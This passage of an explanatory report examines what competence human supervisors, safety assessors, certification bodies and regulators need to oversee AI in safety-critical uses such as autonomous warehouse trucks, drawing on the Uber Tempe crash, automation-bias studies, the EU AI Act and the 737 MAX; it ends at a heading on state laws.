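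Some engineers will use AI-written code without knowing it. Adelard expects ready-made products to contain more and more code written by language models, so a purchased brake controller may include some. The buyer then has to ask the supplier how its engineers checked the code, and needs someone who can judge whether the answer is adequate.

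## Supervising an AI system in operation

After the technician installs a new version of the network, the warehouse supervisor is often the first person who could notice that it behaves badly. He has to recognise the rare moments when a truck does something wrong, stop the truck if necessary and tell people who can correct the fault.

The task of someone who supervises self-driving trucks depends on how the company divides the work between the supervisor and the trucks. Adelard's report for the British nuclear regulator distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in command, the system acts only on request and only on specified tasks. With a human in the loop, a person approves all decisions or only the most important ones. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Adelard considers the second arrangement the most realistic for nuclear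 sites, but warns that it may not suit systems that decide quickly. The truck supervisor is on the loop, because a truck cannot wait for someone to approve its braking.

### From a first doubt to a report

Adelard divides the handling of an error into eight actions, which come down to five steps for the supervisor:

| Step | What the supervisor needs | What training can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that something may be wrong | Knowledge of how this version normally behaves, attention during long quiet periods, a clear view, and permission to raise a doubt without proof | Knowledge of normal behaviour and warning signs |
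| Confirming an error | Knowledge of what the truck should have done, some minutes to check, logs and video, and permission to hold the truck meanwhile | Skill in reading logs and ruling out ordinary causes |
| Diagnosing it | Knowledge of the network and camera, hours or days, records of recent changes, and access to the technician and engineer | Enough knowledge to describe the event and call the right person |
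| Limiting harm | Knowledge of safe ways to stop, a second or less in an emergency, a view of the surroundings, and power to stop the truck without asking | Practised use of the stop control |
| Reporting it | Knowledge of what the engineer needs, a few minutes, the time, place and software version, and a contact who has to respond | Knowledge of what to write and whom to tell |

Training mostly supplies knowledge and skill. The company has to provide the time, information and authority.

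Adelard says that noticing a problem depends greatly on the operator's experience, and it wants operators to raise doubts even if an investigation then finds no fault. But supervisors get little experience of real failures. A supervisor who works 1,800 hours a year and watches 100 trucks that only just meet SIL 2 can expect one dangerous failure about every five and a half years. Some wrong outputs also have no visible symptom, for example when the system fails to detect a worker who then steps aside in time.

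To confirm an error, the supervisor needs something to compare with the truck's behaviour, and could check the log for where the truck usually starts to brake. The supervisor can't rely on the network for an explanation, because Adelard says that current AI technologies cannot meaningfully explain their outputs. Adelard also wants operators to know about recent changes, since a late stop the day after an update is more suspicious.

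The engineer and technician do most of the diagnosis, but the supervisor shouldn't wait for them before limiting the harm. In an emergency, he has to stop the truck before he has confirmed anything. He should also report doubts he can't confirm. One late stop may mean little, but the engineer may already have a similar report from another shift.

The shortage of time is most severe when a truck fails to brake. Suppose it normally starts to slow at a distance $s$ of 2 metres from a person. Until then, a truck that has missed someone looks exactly like one that has not. The time left for the supervisor to notice, decide and press the stop button is

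$$t = \frac{s - v^2/2a}{v} - t_c$$

where $v$ is the truck's speed, $a$ is its braking and $t_c$ is the time the stop command takes to reach it. At 1.5 metres per second, with braking of 1.5 metres per second squared and a command delay of 0.3 seconds, he has about half a second. People usually need longer than this to respond to something unexpected, even when they are looking straight at it. A company that relied on the supervisor to catch missed people would be relying on something he can't do, however well it had trained him.

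### The test car in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) estimated that, in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, an attentive safety driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

Uber asked the driver to watch both the road and the automated system, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Uber relied on her heavily in emergencies. Because the company was worried about false alarms, the software held off braking for one second when it detected a hazard that called for very hard braking, and it did not alert the driver when that second began. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

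#### Training and monitoring

Uber's training programme lasted at least three weeks and included written and driving tests. On a closed course, trainees met motorised dummies that crossed the road away from a crosswalk, as the pedestrian in Tempe did. By the time of the crash, the driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* puts her total experience in that mode at 152 hours. She had no disciplinary record and had received a bonus for her performance.

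She therefore had the knowledge for the task, but she wasn't watching the road. A camera in the car showed that she was looking down towards where she had put her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

Supervisors could have seen this behaviour on the camera recordings, but they rarely checked them, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Yet the company knew that phones were a problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. In autumn 2017 it had also removed the second person from each car, partly to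 run more cars.

#### Who was at fault

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against "automation complacency". The NTSB uses this term for inadequate monitoring of an automated system, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

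Marc Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB recognised that losing vigilance is inevitable on such a routine task, and then blamed the driver for losing it. This is a fair criticism of any account that blames only the driver. However, the driver had some control over watching television, which is different from losing concentration while trying to pay attention. Uber needed to guard against both, because they endanger pedestrians equally.

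#### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car again, so the person in the driving seat no longer had to use the tablet. That person could sit there for at most two hours without a break and four hours per shift. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also expanded its training to cover fatigue, distraction and emergency manoeuvres.

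Other changes made the driver's task easier. Uber removed the one-second delay, reduced the top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, this braking prevented a collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement without any response from a driver. The simulations assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real figure might be lower. The NTSB said that adding the second operator and the new monitoring "begins to address" the failures of oversight. Uber restarted testing on a one-mile loop, so a lack of crashes there would have been weak evidence that the new arrangements worked.

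The problem also affects ordinary drivers. In March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. The NTSB's recommendations included better systems for detecting driver distraction.

### Whether training prevents automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The supervisor would make an error of commission by clearing a faulty truck for use because its screen reported no fault, and an error of omission by not intervening when a truck failed to detect someone and gave no warning.

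*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of medical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and bias and concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

#### Physicians with AI training

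A randomised trial in Pakistan tested physicians already trained in AI. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar, 2025), the 20-hour training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The physicians then diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

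The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports on 44 physicians, 22 in each group. The group with error-free advice scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, and the other group scored about 73 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21). If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

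The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make the physicians immune to wrong AI advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so some of the difference may come from correct advice helping rather than wrong advice doing harm. Written cases leave out much of what a physician would learn from a real patient.

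#### Experience and practice

Experience offers some protection against accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced assessed 82 and 46 per cent correctly. A warehouse company could therefore expect an experienced supervisor to do better than a new one, but not to catch every error.

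Training people about automation bias seems to reduce only some kinds of error. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues used a simulated flight task and found that such training reduced errors of commission but not of omission. They also found that pairs did no better than individuals. That finding is a reason for caution about Uber's second operator, although Uber gave its two operators different main tasks, which may work better than having both watch for the same thing.

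Experiencing a system's failures during training may prepare overseers better than being told about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still incompletely. The sample was small, and the experiment does not show how long the effect would last in a job where failures are years apart.

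Educators are starting to use this approach with AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built application. The paper notes little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of medical training.

#### Help at the moment of decision

Another approach is to warn people when a recommendation may be wrong. A later randomised trial gave 72 physicians trained in AI use six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The effect depends on how often the warnings are right, and models that share a weakness may all rate the same mistake as correct.

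Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and found that complicated or misleading explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. Getting users to check the output for themselves looked more promising than giving them more explanation.

For the truck, a useful warning would come from a different kind of sensor. If a laser scanner detects an object in the aisle and the network detects no person, the supervisor's screen could flag the disagreement. It would also flag many harmless disagreements about pallets, so the company would have to find out how many alarms a supervisor can handle before he starts ignoring them.

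### Whether people lose skills

Adelard warns that operators could also become less skilled if they rely too much on an AI system to catch mistakes. It expects operators, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves, but leaves the full definition of their competence to future research.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths (polyps) in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced a polyp-detecting AI system at the end of 2021. Doctors there then used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

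Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation for the result, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Anything else that changed over the same six months could have contributed. For instance, the centres did many more colonoscopies in total in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without AI.

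A stronger study would randomly choose which centres introduce the system first and test the same doctors without it at regular intervals. It would also show whether their performance recovers after a few weeks without AI. Recovery would suggest a change of habit more than a lasting loss of skill.

The truck's supervisor seldom has to guide a stopped truck out of an aisle by hand, so he could lose the ability to do it. The company can test this directly by asking him to do it every few months. The test costs little and doesn't require settling the dispute about colonoscopy.

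### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU AI Act is unusual in requiring both that systems be designed for human oversight and that the people overseeing them be able to do so. Article 14, which covers the design of high-risk systems, requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments above suggest that this awareness helps but is not enough.

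Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Training alone doesn't meet this requirement. A supervisor who has to ask a manager before he stops a machine lacks the necessary authority, however well trained he is. The article doesn't say how much competence is necessary or how to prove it, so the deployer has to work this out for each system.

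Article 4 also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. Providers and deployers originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, roughly the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level.

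This widens the difference between the two duties. An hour-long online course for all staff might help meet Article 4, but it would be very poor evidence that a particular person can oversee a high-risk system as Article 26(2) requires.

The duties also have different dates:

| Provision | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff | Since 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
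| Article 14 | Design high-risk systems for effective oversight | From 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, or 2 August 2028 for systems in products under other EU laws |
| Article 26(2) | Assign competent people with authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment came into force. A company that delays all preparation until December 2027 because "the AI Act was postponed" would overlook Article 4.

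For the truck, the Machinery Regulation will probably matter more than these articles. It requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function where relevant. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely and get a complete and accurate view of its operation. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need their intervention. A network can't alert them to a person it has missed, so a second sensor would have to do this. These are requirements for the machine. The employer still has to decide how well trained the supervisor must be.

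### Rules for safety drivers and remote operators

Road and maritime rules are more specific about the person supervising the system, but their requirements differ. In 2018, Arizona required Uber's driver to hold only an ordinary driving licence. Uber itself required at least one to three years of driving experience, depending on age, and set limits on past traffic offences.

California's rules for test drivers have required three years with a licence, a good driving record and completion of the manufacturer's training programme. Britain's code of practice on trials, which is guidance, expects a safety driver, whether in the car or elsewhere, to hold a licence for that type of vehicle and to be trained in the automated system. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that operate regular services without anyone in charge inside the vehicle, so much of the responsibility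 for remote staff will fall on those companies.

Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles requires a "technical supervisor", who can shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor needs either a degree in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering or a state-certified technician's qualification. They also need a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. An engineer may be better at working out why a vehicle has stopped, but there is little reason to think a degree helps someone stay attentive through a quiet night shift. Requiring a technical qualification may also exclude experienced drivers who would be good at the job.

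The international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) requires deck officers to hold a certificate based on training, assessment and time at sea, and to show every five years that they are still competent. The convention was written for people on board, but a remote operator sits in an office ashore. The operator can't feel the ship roll or hear the engine change, and may have several ships to watch.

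The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, published a competence standard for remote operators in 2021. An operator may therefore meet a company's standard some years before a binding international one exists.

Meeting the road rules mostly shows that a person can drive or understands the vehicle. These abilities matter once the person takes over, but they are little evidence that the person will notice the need to take over after an hour in which nothing has happened. The operator in Tempe failed at this part of the job. Driving records can't show whether someone will notice either, because steering gives an ordinary driver a reason to watch the road.

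### Can anyone do the job?

Some critics think rules on human oversight often give people a task nobody can perform. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including watching for rare failures. The operator then gets less practice, yet has to take over when the situation is unusually difficult.

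Laboratory work supports part of this argument. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for objects such as tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did, which is still far more often than a truck fails dangerously.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. He thinks the policies may also do harm, because they make a flawed system look acceptable and shift responsibility to the person overseeing it. He wants institutions to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

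The opposing view is that a company can make the task easier until someone can do it. If the truck travels at 0.75 metres per second instead of 1.5, the supervisor has about 2.1 seconds to react instead of half a second. If the truck keeps its speed but normally starts to slow 4 metres before a person instead of 2, the supervisor has about 1.9 seconds. Both changes slow work in the warehouse, and the supervisor still has to be looking at the right truck.

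Simulated failures can give supervisors regular practice with events that are rare in operation. Airports project images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, which keeps screeners in practice and measures how many of the weapons they find. The warehouse company could switch off a truck's person detection and drive the truck towards a dummy in a closed-off aisle, during a normal shift and without warning the supervisor. One such test a month would give him more than 60 simulated failures for every real one he could expect to see. Uber's trainees also encountered dummies, but on a closed course where they knew that something would happen.

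Real authority is simpler to provide, but managers can easily undermine it. A supervisor who may stop any truck will soon hesitate if his manager complains about every unnecessary stop. The company can check for this by recording what happens after each unnecessary stop. If a year passes without one, the supervisors may be very accurate, or they may be afraid to stop a truck.

These measures answer the critics well when the supervisor has at least several seconds to react and can see what he needs to. They also provide the evidence that Ben Green asks for, because the company can count how many staged failures each supervisor notices. If the supervisor would have only half a second to make an emergency stop, the company should rely on a scanner or a lower speed limit instead and claim no credit for him in the safety case. He would still be useful for catching problems that develop over hours,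 such as a truck that has stopped late three times since the morning.

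## Assessing and certifying AI systems

Before a warehouse company uses the trucks around people, an independent safety assessor has to judge whether the stop function is safe enough. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), a British guide to this job, includes judging the safety requirements themselves in the assessor's work. A truck that stops for every upright person could meet its requirements and still be unsafe if those requirements left out people who are crouching.

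### From planning to judgement

An assessment of the truck would go roughly as follows:

1. The assessor finds out what the truck is for, where it will work and which versions of the network and camera it uses, and then writes a plan. The plan also explains why the assessor is competent to assess this truck.
2. The assessor reads the safety case and test records, interviews the engineers and watches some of the tests.
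3. The assessor checks what people said against measurements and records, and follows up anything odd.
4. The assessor reaches a judgement. Under IEC 61508 this can be acceptance, acceptance with conditions or rejection.
5. The assessor reports the judgement with reasons, and later checks that the manufacturer has done what the report required.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that the standard expects several assessments as the design develops. Many engineers instead think of assessment as one audit at the end of a project. Intertek sells such assessments, but there is a good practical reason to start early. An assessor who sees the plan for collecting images can point out that they will all come from one warehouse. If the assessor notices this only after training, correcting it could take the manufacturer months, and everyone will hope the assessor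 decides it doesn't matter.

### How independent the assessor must be

Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1 sets a minimum level of independence. For work on the system as a whole, such as hazard analysis, installation and modification, the minimum depends on how much harm a failure could do. For the development of the control system and its software, it depends on the SIL. The two scales have the same pattern, although a given consequence does not always go with the SIL beside it here:

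| Consequence of a failure | SIL | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

An independent person has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has separate management and resources. Where two levels of independence appear, the stronger one is more appropriate if the developers lack experience of similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new.

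The truck's stop function is SIL 2 and its failure could kill one person. For the laser scanner version, an assessor from the same company who had no part in the project might be independent enough. The neural network version uses new technology, so the manufacturer should have at least a separate department do the assessment. According to Intertek, this rising scale of independence is meant to protect against confirmation bias as well as technical error.

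Suppose the manufacturer chooses Lind, who works in another department and earlier assessed Keller's competence. He is independent of the design, but the evidence includes competence records, one of which he wrote, so someone else should review that record.

Independence also does nothing for the assessor's understanding. A tax lawyer from another company would be more independent than Lind.

### What an assessor has to know

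The ISA Working Group divides what an assessor needs into technical skills, behaviour and knowledge. Technical skills include analysing hazards, reviewing safety cases, auditing and writing reports. Assessors should understand every task, even those they cannot carry out themselves. Behaviour includes forming a judgement, interviewing people well, resisting improper influence and noticing when independence is at risk. Knowledge covers the industry, the technology, the law and the relevant standards.

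The framework dates from 2013 and gives formal methods and embedded real-time systems as examples of technology. It doesn't mention machine learning. An assessor with 15 years' experience of conventional trucks would meet much of it, but would have gaps when assessing the network:

| Part of the framework | What carries over | What conventional experience does not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Working out who could be hurt if the truck brakes late | Knowing what makes a network miss people, such as a different lens or an unusual posture |
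| Safety requirements | Checking the stopping distance and the time allowed for braking | Judging whether a set of pictures adequately defines "a person in the path" |
| Test evidence | Measuring braking and checking that testers followed the plan | Judging whether the test images are independent of training and varied enough |
| Clues to problems | Noticing missing approvals or inconsistent logs | Recognising when a test result is too good |
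| Knowledge of past failures | Knowing how scanners, relays and brakes fail | Learning from finished projects with networks, because there are few |
| Behaviour | Persistence, integrity and clear reporting | Knowing where one's own understanding of networks stops |

An experienced assessor could miss a serious problem in how images are divided between training and testing. Suppose the developers film 200 encounters between a truck and a person and take 50 images from each film. They choose 20 per cent of the 10,000 images at random for testing and train the network on the rest. Lind confirms that no file is in both sets. The network detects the person in 1,998 of the 2,000 test images, and all the paperwork is in order.

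Neighbouring images in a film are nearly identical. If a random 20 per cent of the images are set aside for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test image are also in the test set is only about 4 per cent ($0.2^2$). About 96 per cent of the test images therefore have an almost exact copy in the training data, so the test is little better than one on the training images themselves.

A machine learning specialist would probably ask at once how the developers had divided the images between training and testing. They should have kept all the images from each film in the same set, which would leave 40 films for testing. Even if the network detected the person in all 40, the developers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 7 in 100 encounters. Once Lind knows that this question exists, he could learn to ask it in an afternoon.

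#### Combining skills in a team

One person rarely has all these skills, and the ISA Working Group accepts an assessment team that is competent as a whole. The manufacturer could pair Lind with a machine learning specialist, even if the specialist has never assessed a safety function.

A team can still miss problems that fall between its members' subjects. The specialist may confirm that the test was statistically sound, and Lind that the safety case refers to it correctly, without either checking whether the people in the test images dress and move like the people in this warehouse. Under the framework, a lead assessor usually needs a higher level of competence. For the truck, the leader should understand enough of both subjects to notice a question that nobody has answered.

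Buyers of assessments have a similar difficulty, because the framework requires them to be competent to judge the evidence of an assessor's competence, or to get advice from someone who is. A small manufacturer may be hiring an assessor because nobody on its staff understands the subject. According to the framework, buyers do not usually specify behavioural competence, so they may learn little about whether an assessor can resist pressure from an impatient customer.

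#### Testing the assessors

Some companies test their assessors directly. *Functional Safety Assessments & IEC 61508* (Nunns) describes a scheme at ABB, an engineering company whose centres in 25 countries build safety systems mainly for oil, gas and petrochemical plants. Candidates must have worked on safety projects for at least two years and have completed three internal courses. They then submit evidence of their experience, and become provisional assessors if it is good enough.

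Candidates then spend three days on a course, two-thirds of it in groups assessing a real project. The trainers have removed confidential details and planted errors and omissions. Afterwards, experienced assessors watch the candidates carry out an agreed number of real assessments before ABB gives them full status. Candidates also receive checklists, but Nunns warns that these are only a reminder and should not drive the assessment.

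Exercises with planted errors would suit learned components well because assessors seldom find out whether their past approvals were right. A company could prepare a safety case for the truck in which neighbouring images appear in both the training and test sets, the test camera differs from the truck's, and a good average hides a high miss rate for crouching people. It could then count how many of these problems each candidate finds. However, such an exercise contains only mistakes that its writers already know about. Nunns also gives no figures on how candidates performed or whether their later assessments were better.

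### Who checks the certification bodies

A manufacturer can also ask a certification body to assess the truck and issue a certificate. The usual reason for a customer to trust that body is accreditation, formal recognition that a certification or inspection body is competent. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and DAkkS in Germany, review certification bodies' procedures and records and watch their staff at work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements.

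Accreditation covers a stated scope. A body accredited to certify laser scanners has not shown that it can assess a neural network, so customers should check the scope as well as the accreditation logo.

#### Notified bodies

In the EU, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under a particular law. Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for notified bodies that assess high-risk AI systems. They must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither they nor the staff responsible for assessments may take part in developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, and they may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence.

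Article 31 requires a notified body to have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. They need experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, data and data computing, and the Act's requirements. A notified body can use outside experts but must have enough in-house competence to evaluate their work. This is similar to the "intelligent customer" capability that HSE expects of companies that outsource safety work. The article does not specify a degree, an examination or a number of years' experience, so the national authorities that designate these bodies have to decide what is enough.

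The article also affects fewer systems than one might expect, because for most standalone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. The Machinery Regulation separately requires a notified body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether these words cover a network that stays fixed between releases, so the manufacturer should settle this before deciding whether to self-certify the stop function.

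#### Certifying a management system

A company can obtain a certificate for the way it manages AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its work on AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds to the general standard for management system certification by specifying what auditors and other staff must know about AI and how long an audit should take.

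Auditors certifying a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examine how it sets goals, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects mistakes, so the certificate does not show that any product is safe. They look at a sample of the company's work, which may not include the truck. Suppose the manufacturer's procedure requires a competent person to set a maximum miss rate before each test. The engineer sets 10 per cent for crouching people, the network misses 9 per cent, and everyone signs the required forms. The auditor could find that the company followed its procedure, even though the truck fails to detect that many people.

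The general standard for these certification bodies prohibits companies from putting the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. A buyer can still treat the certificate as useful evidence that the company keeps records and has someone responsible for problems, but should also ask for the evidence about the truck.

### Continuous auditing

A certificate for one version of a model may be out of date a few months later, since changing the model can require fresh approval. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes TS 104 008, a specification from the European standards organisation ETSI that replaces occasional reviews with repeated cycles of assessment.

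The provider first collects the requirements that laws, standards and contracts place on its system. It turns them into risks, measurements and limits that software can check. In each cycle, the software gathers evidence such as logs, test results and data samples, compares it with the limits and updates a record of whether the system conforms. A cycle can start on a fixed date or after an event such as a model update, drift or a fall in performance. The record also names the people responsible for dealing with each system's risks.

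The provider can review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to them. A certification body could also use them to base a certificate on current data. For the truck, such a cycle would start automatically after each retraining, so nobody would have to remember to request it.

The people who choose the measurements and limits need most of the competence. The update described earlier left accuracy at 99 per cent but raised the share of crouching people the network missed from 1 to 10 per cent. If the only limit were 99 per cent accuracy, the software would report every day that the system conforms, both before and after the update. An outside auditor should therefore examine the choice of measurements before relying on the results, particularly if the provider made that choice. An auditor who sees a satisfactory result every morning for a year also has to resist automation bias.

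### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let a manufacturer's own employees do part of the certification. The best-known failure of this arrangement is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control function called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software with no learned component, and engineers could read its rules, so the opacity of neural networks played no part in what the reviewers missed.

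The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing to carry out certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees made findings for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. A sensible reason for this arrangement is that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft much better than a regulator can, and the FAA could not hire enough people to replace them.

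#### What the reviews found

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, found in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about these changes, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training did not.

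The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that, in Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed designers to assume a response within four seconds. Several of the employees acting for the FAA knew about the session but did not report it to the agency.

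The FAA's independent staff therefore did not know enough, and the Boeing staff who did were not independent. An assessment needs people with both qualities. A certification body could repeat this mistake with the truck if its inspectors knew nothing about neural networks and accepted whatever the manufacturer's specialist told them about the test images.

#### What changed in US law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and can penalise managers who interfere with that person's work. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors, such as how quickly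 pilots react. The Act also authorised money to recruit and train FAA specialists.

An expert panel set up under the Act reviewed Boeing in 2024. It found that the company had reorganised its delegated staff, which reduced opportunities for interference. However, managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and the order of layoffs, so the law improved the delegates' position but did not make them independent of their employer.

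### What regulators know about AI

A regulator that checks other people's AI assessments needs some expertise of its own. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity and safety risks. Member states must reassess these needs every year. Other regulators seek outside advice, as Britain's ONR did when it commissioned Adelard to advise on AI in nuclear plants, but this works only if someone at the regulator can judge the advice.

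Recent US reports describe serious shortages, especially for the most capable general-purpose models. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the federal centre that evaluates AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the findings, while others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

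Hiring qualified assessors is a large part of the problem. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which pays more than universities can. Felt and Pan (2026) write in *Governance of AI* that governments face the same competition for staff. In the Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer reported knowing nobody in the Trump administration who had worked on the most advanced models, and doubted that the administration could soon write a good safety standard.

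This evidence is limited because two of the pieces are opinion, a budget measures competence only indirectly, and nobody tested what the staff could do. The reports also concern a few very large models, so they do not show whether a machinery inspector could assess a truck. That would be fairly easy to test by giving the inspector a safety case with planted errors.

### New laws on AI auditors

In 2026, US states began to regulate who may audit AI systems, mainly because of concern about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). Auditing these models requires a wider range of skills than assessing the truck's network. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cites guidelines for policymakers that list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. Evaluators also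 need operational competence, because misconfigured tests of AI agents caused real security incidents in 2026.

#### California and Illinois

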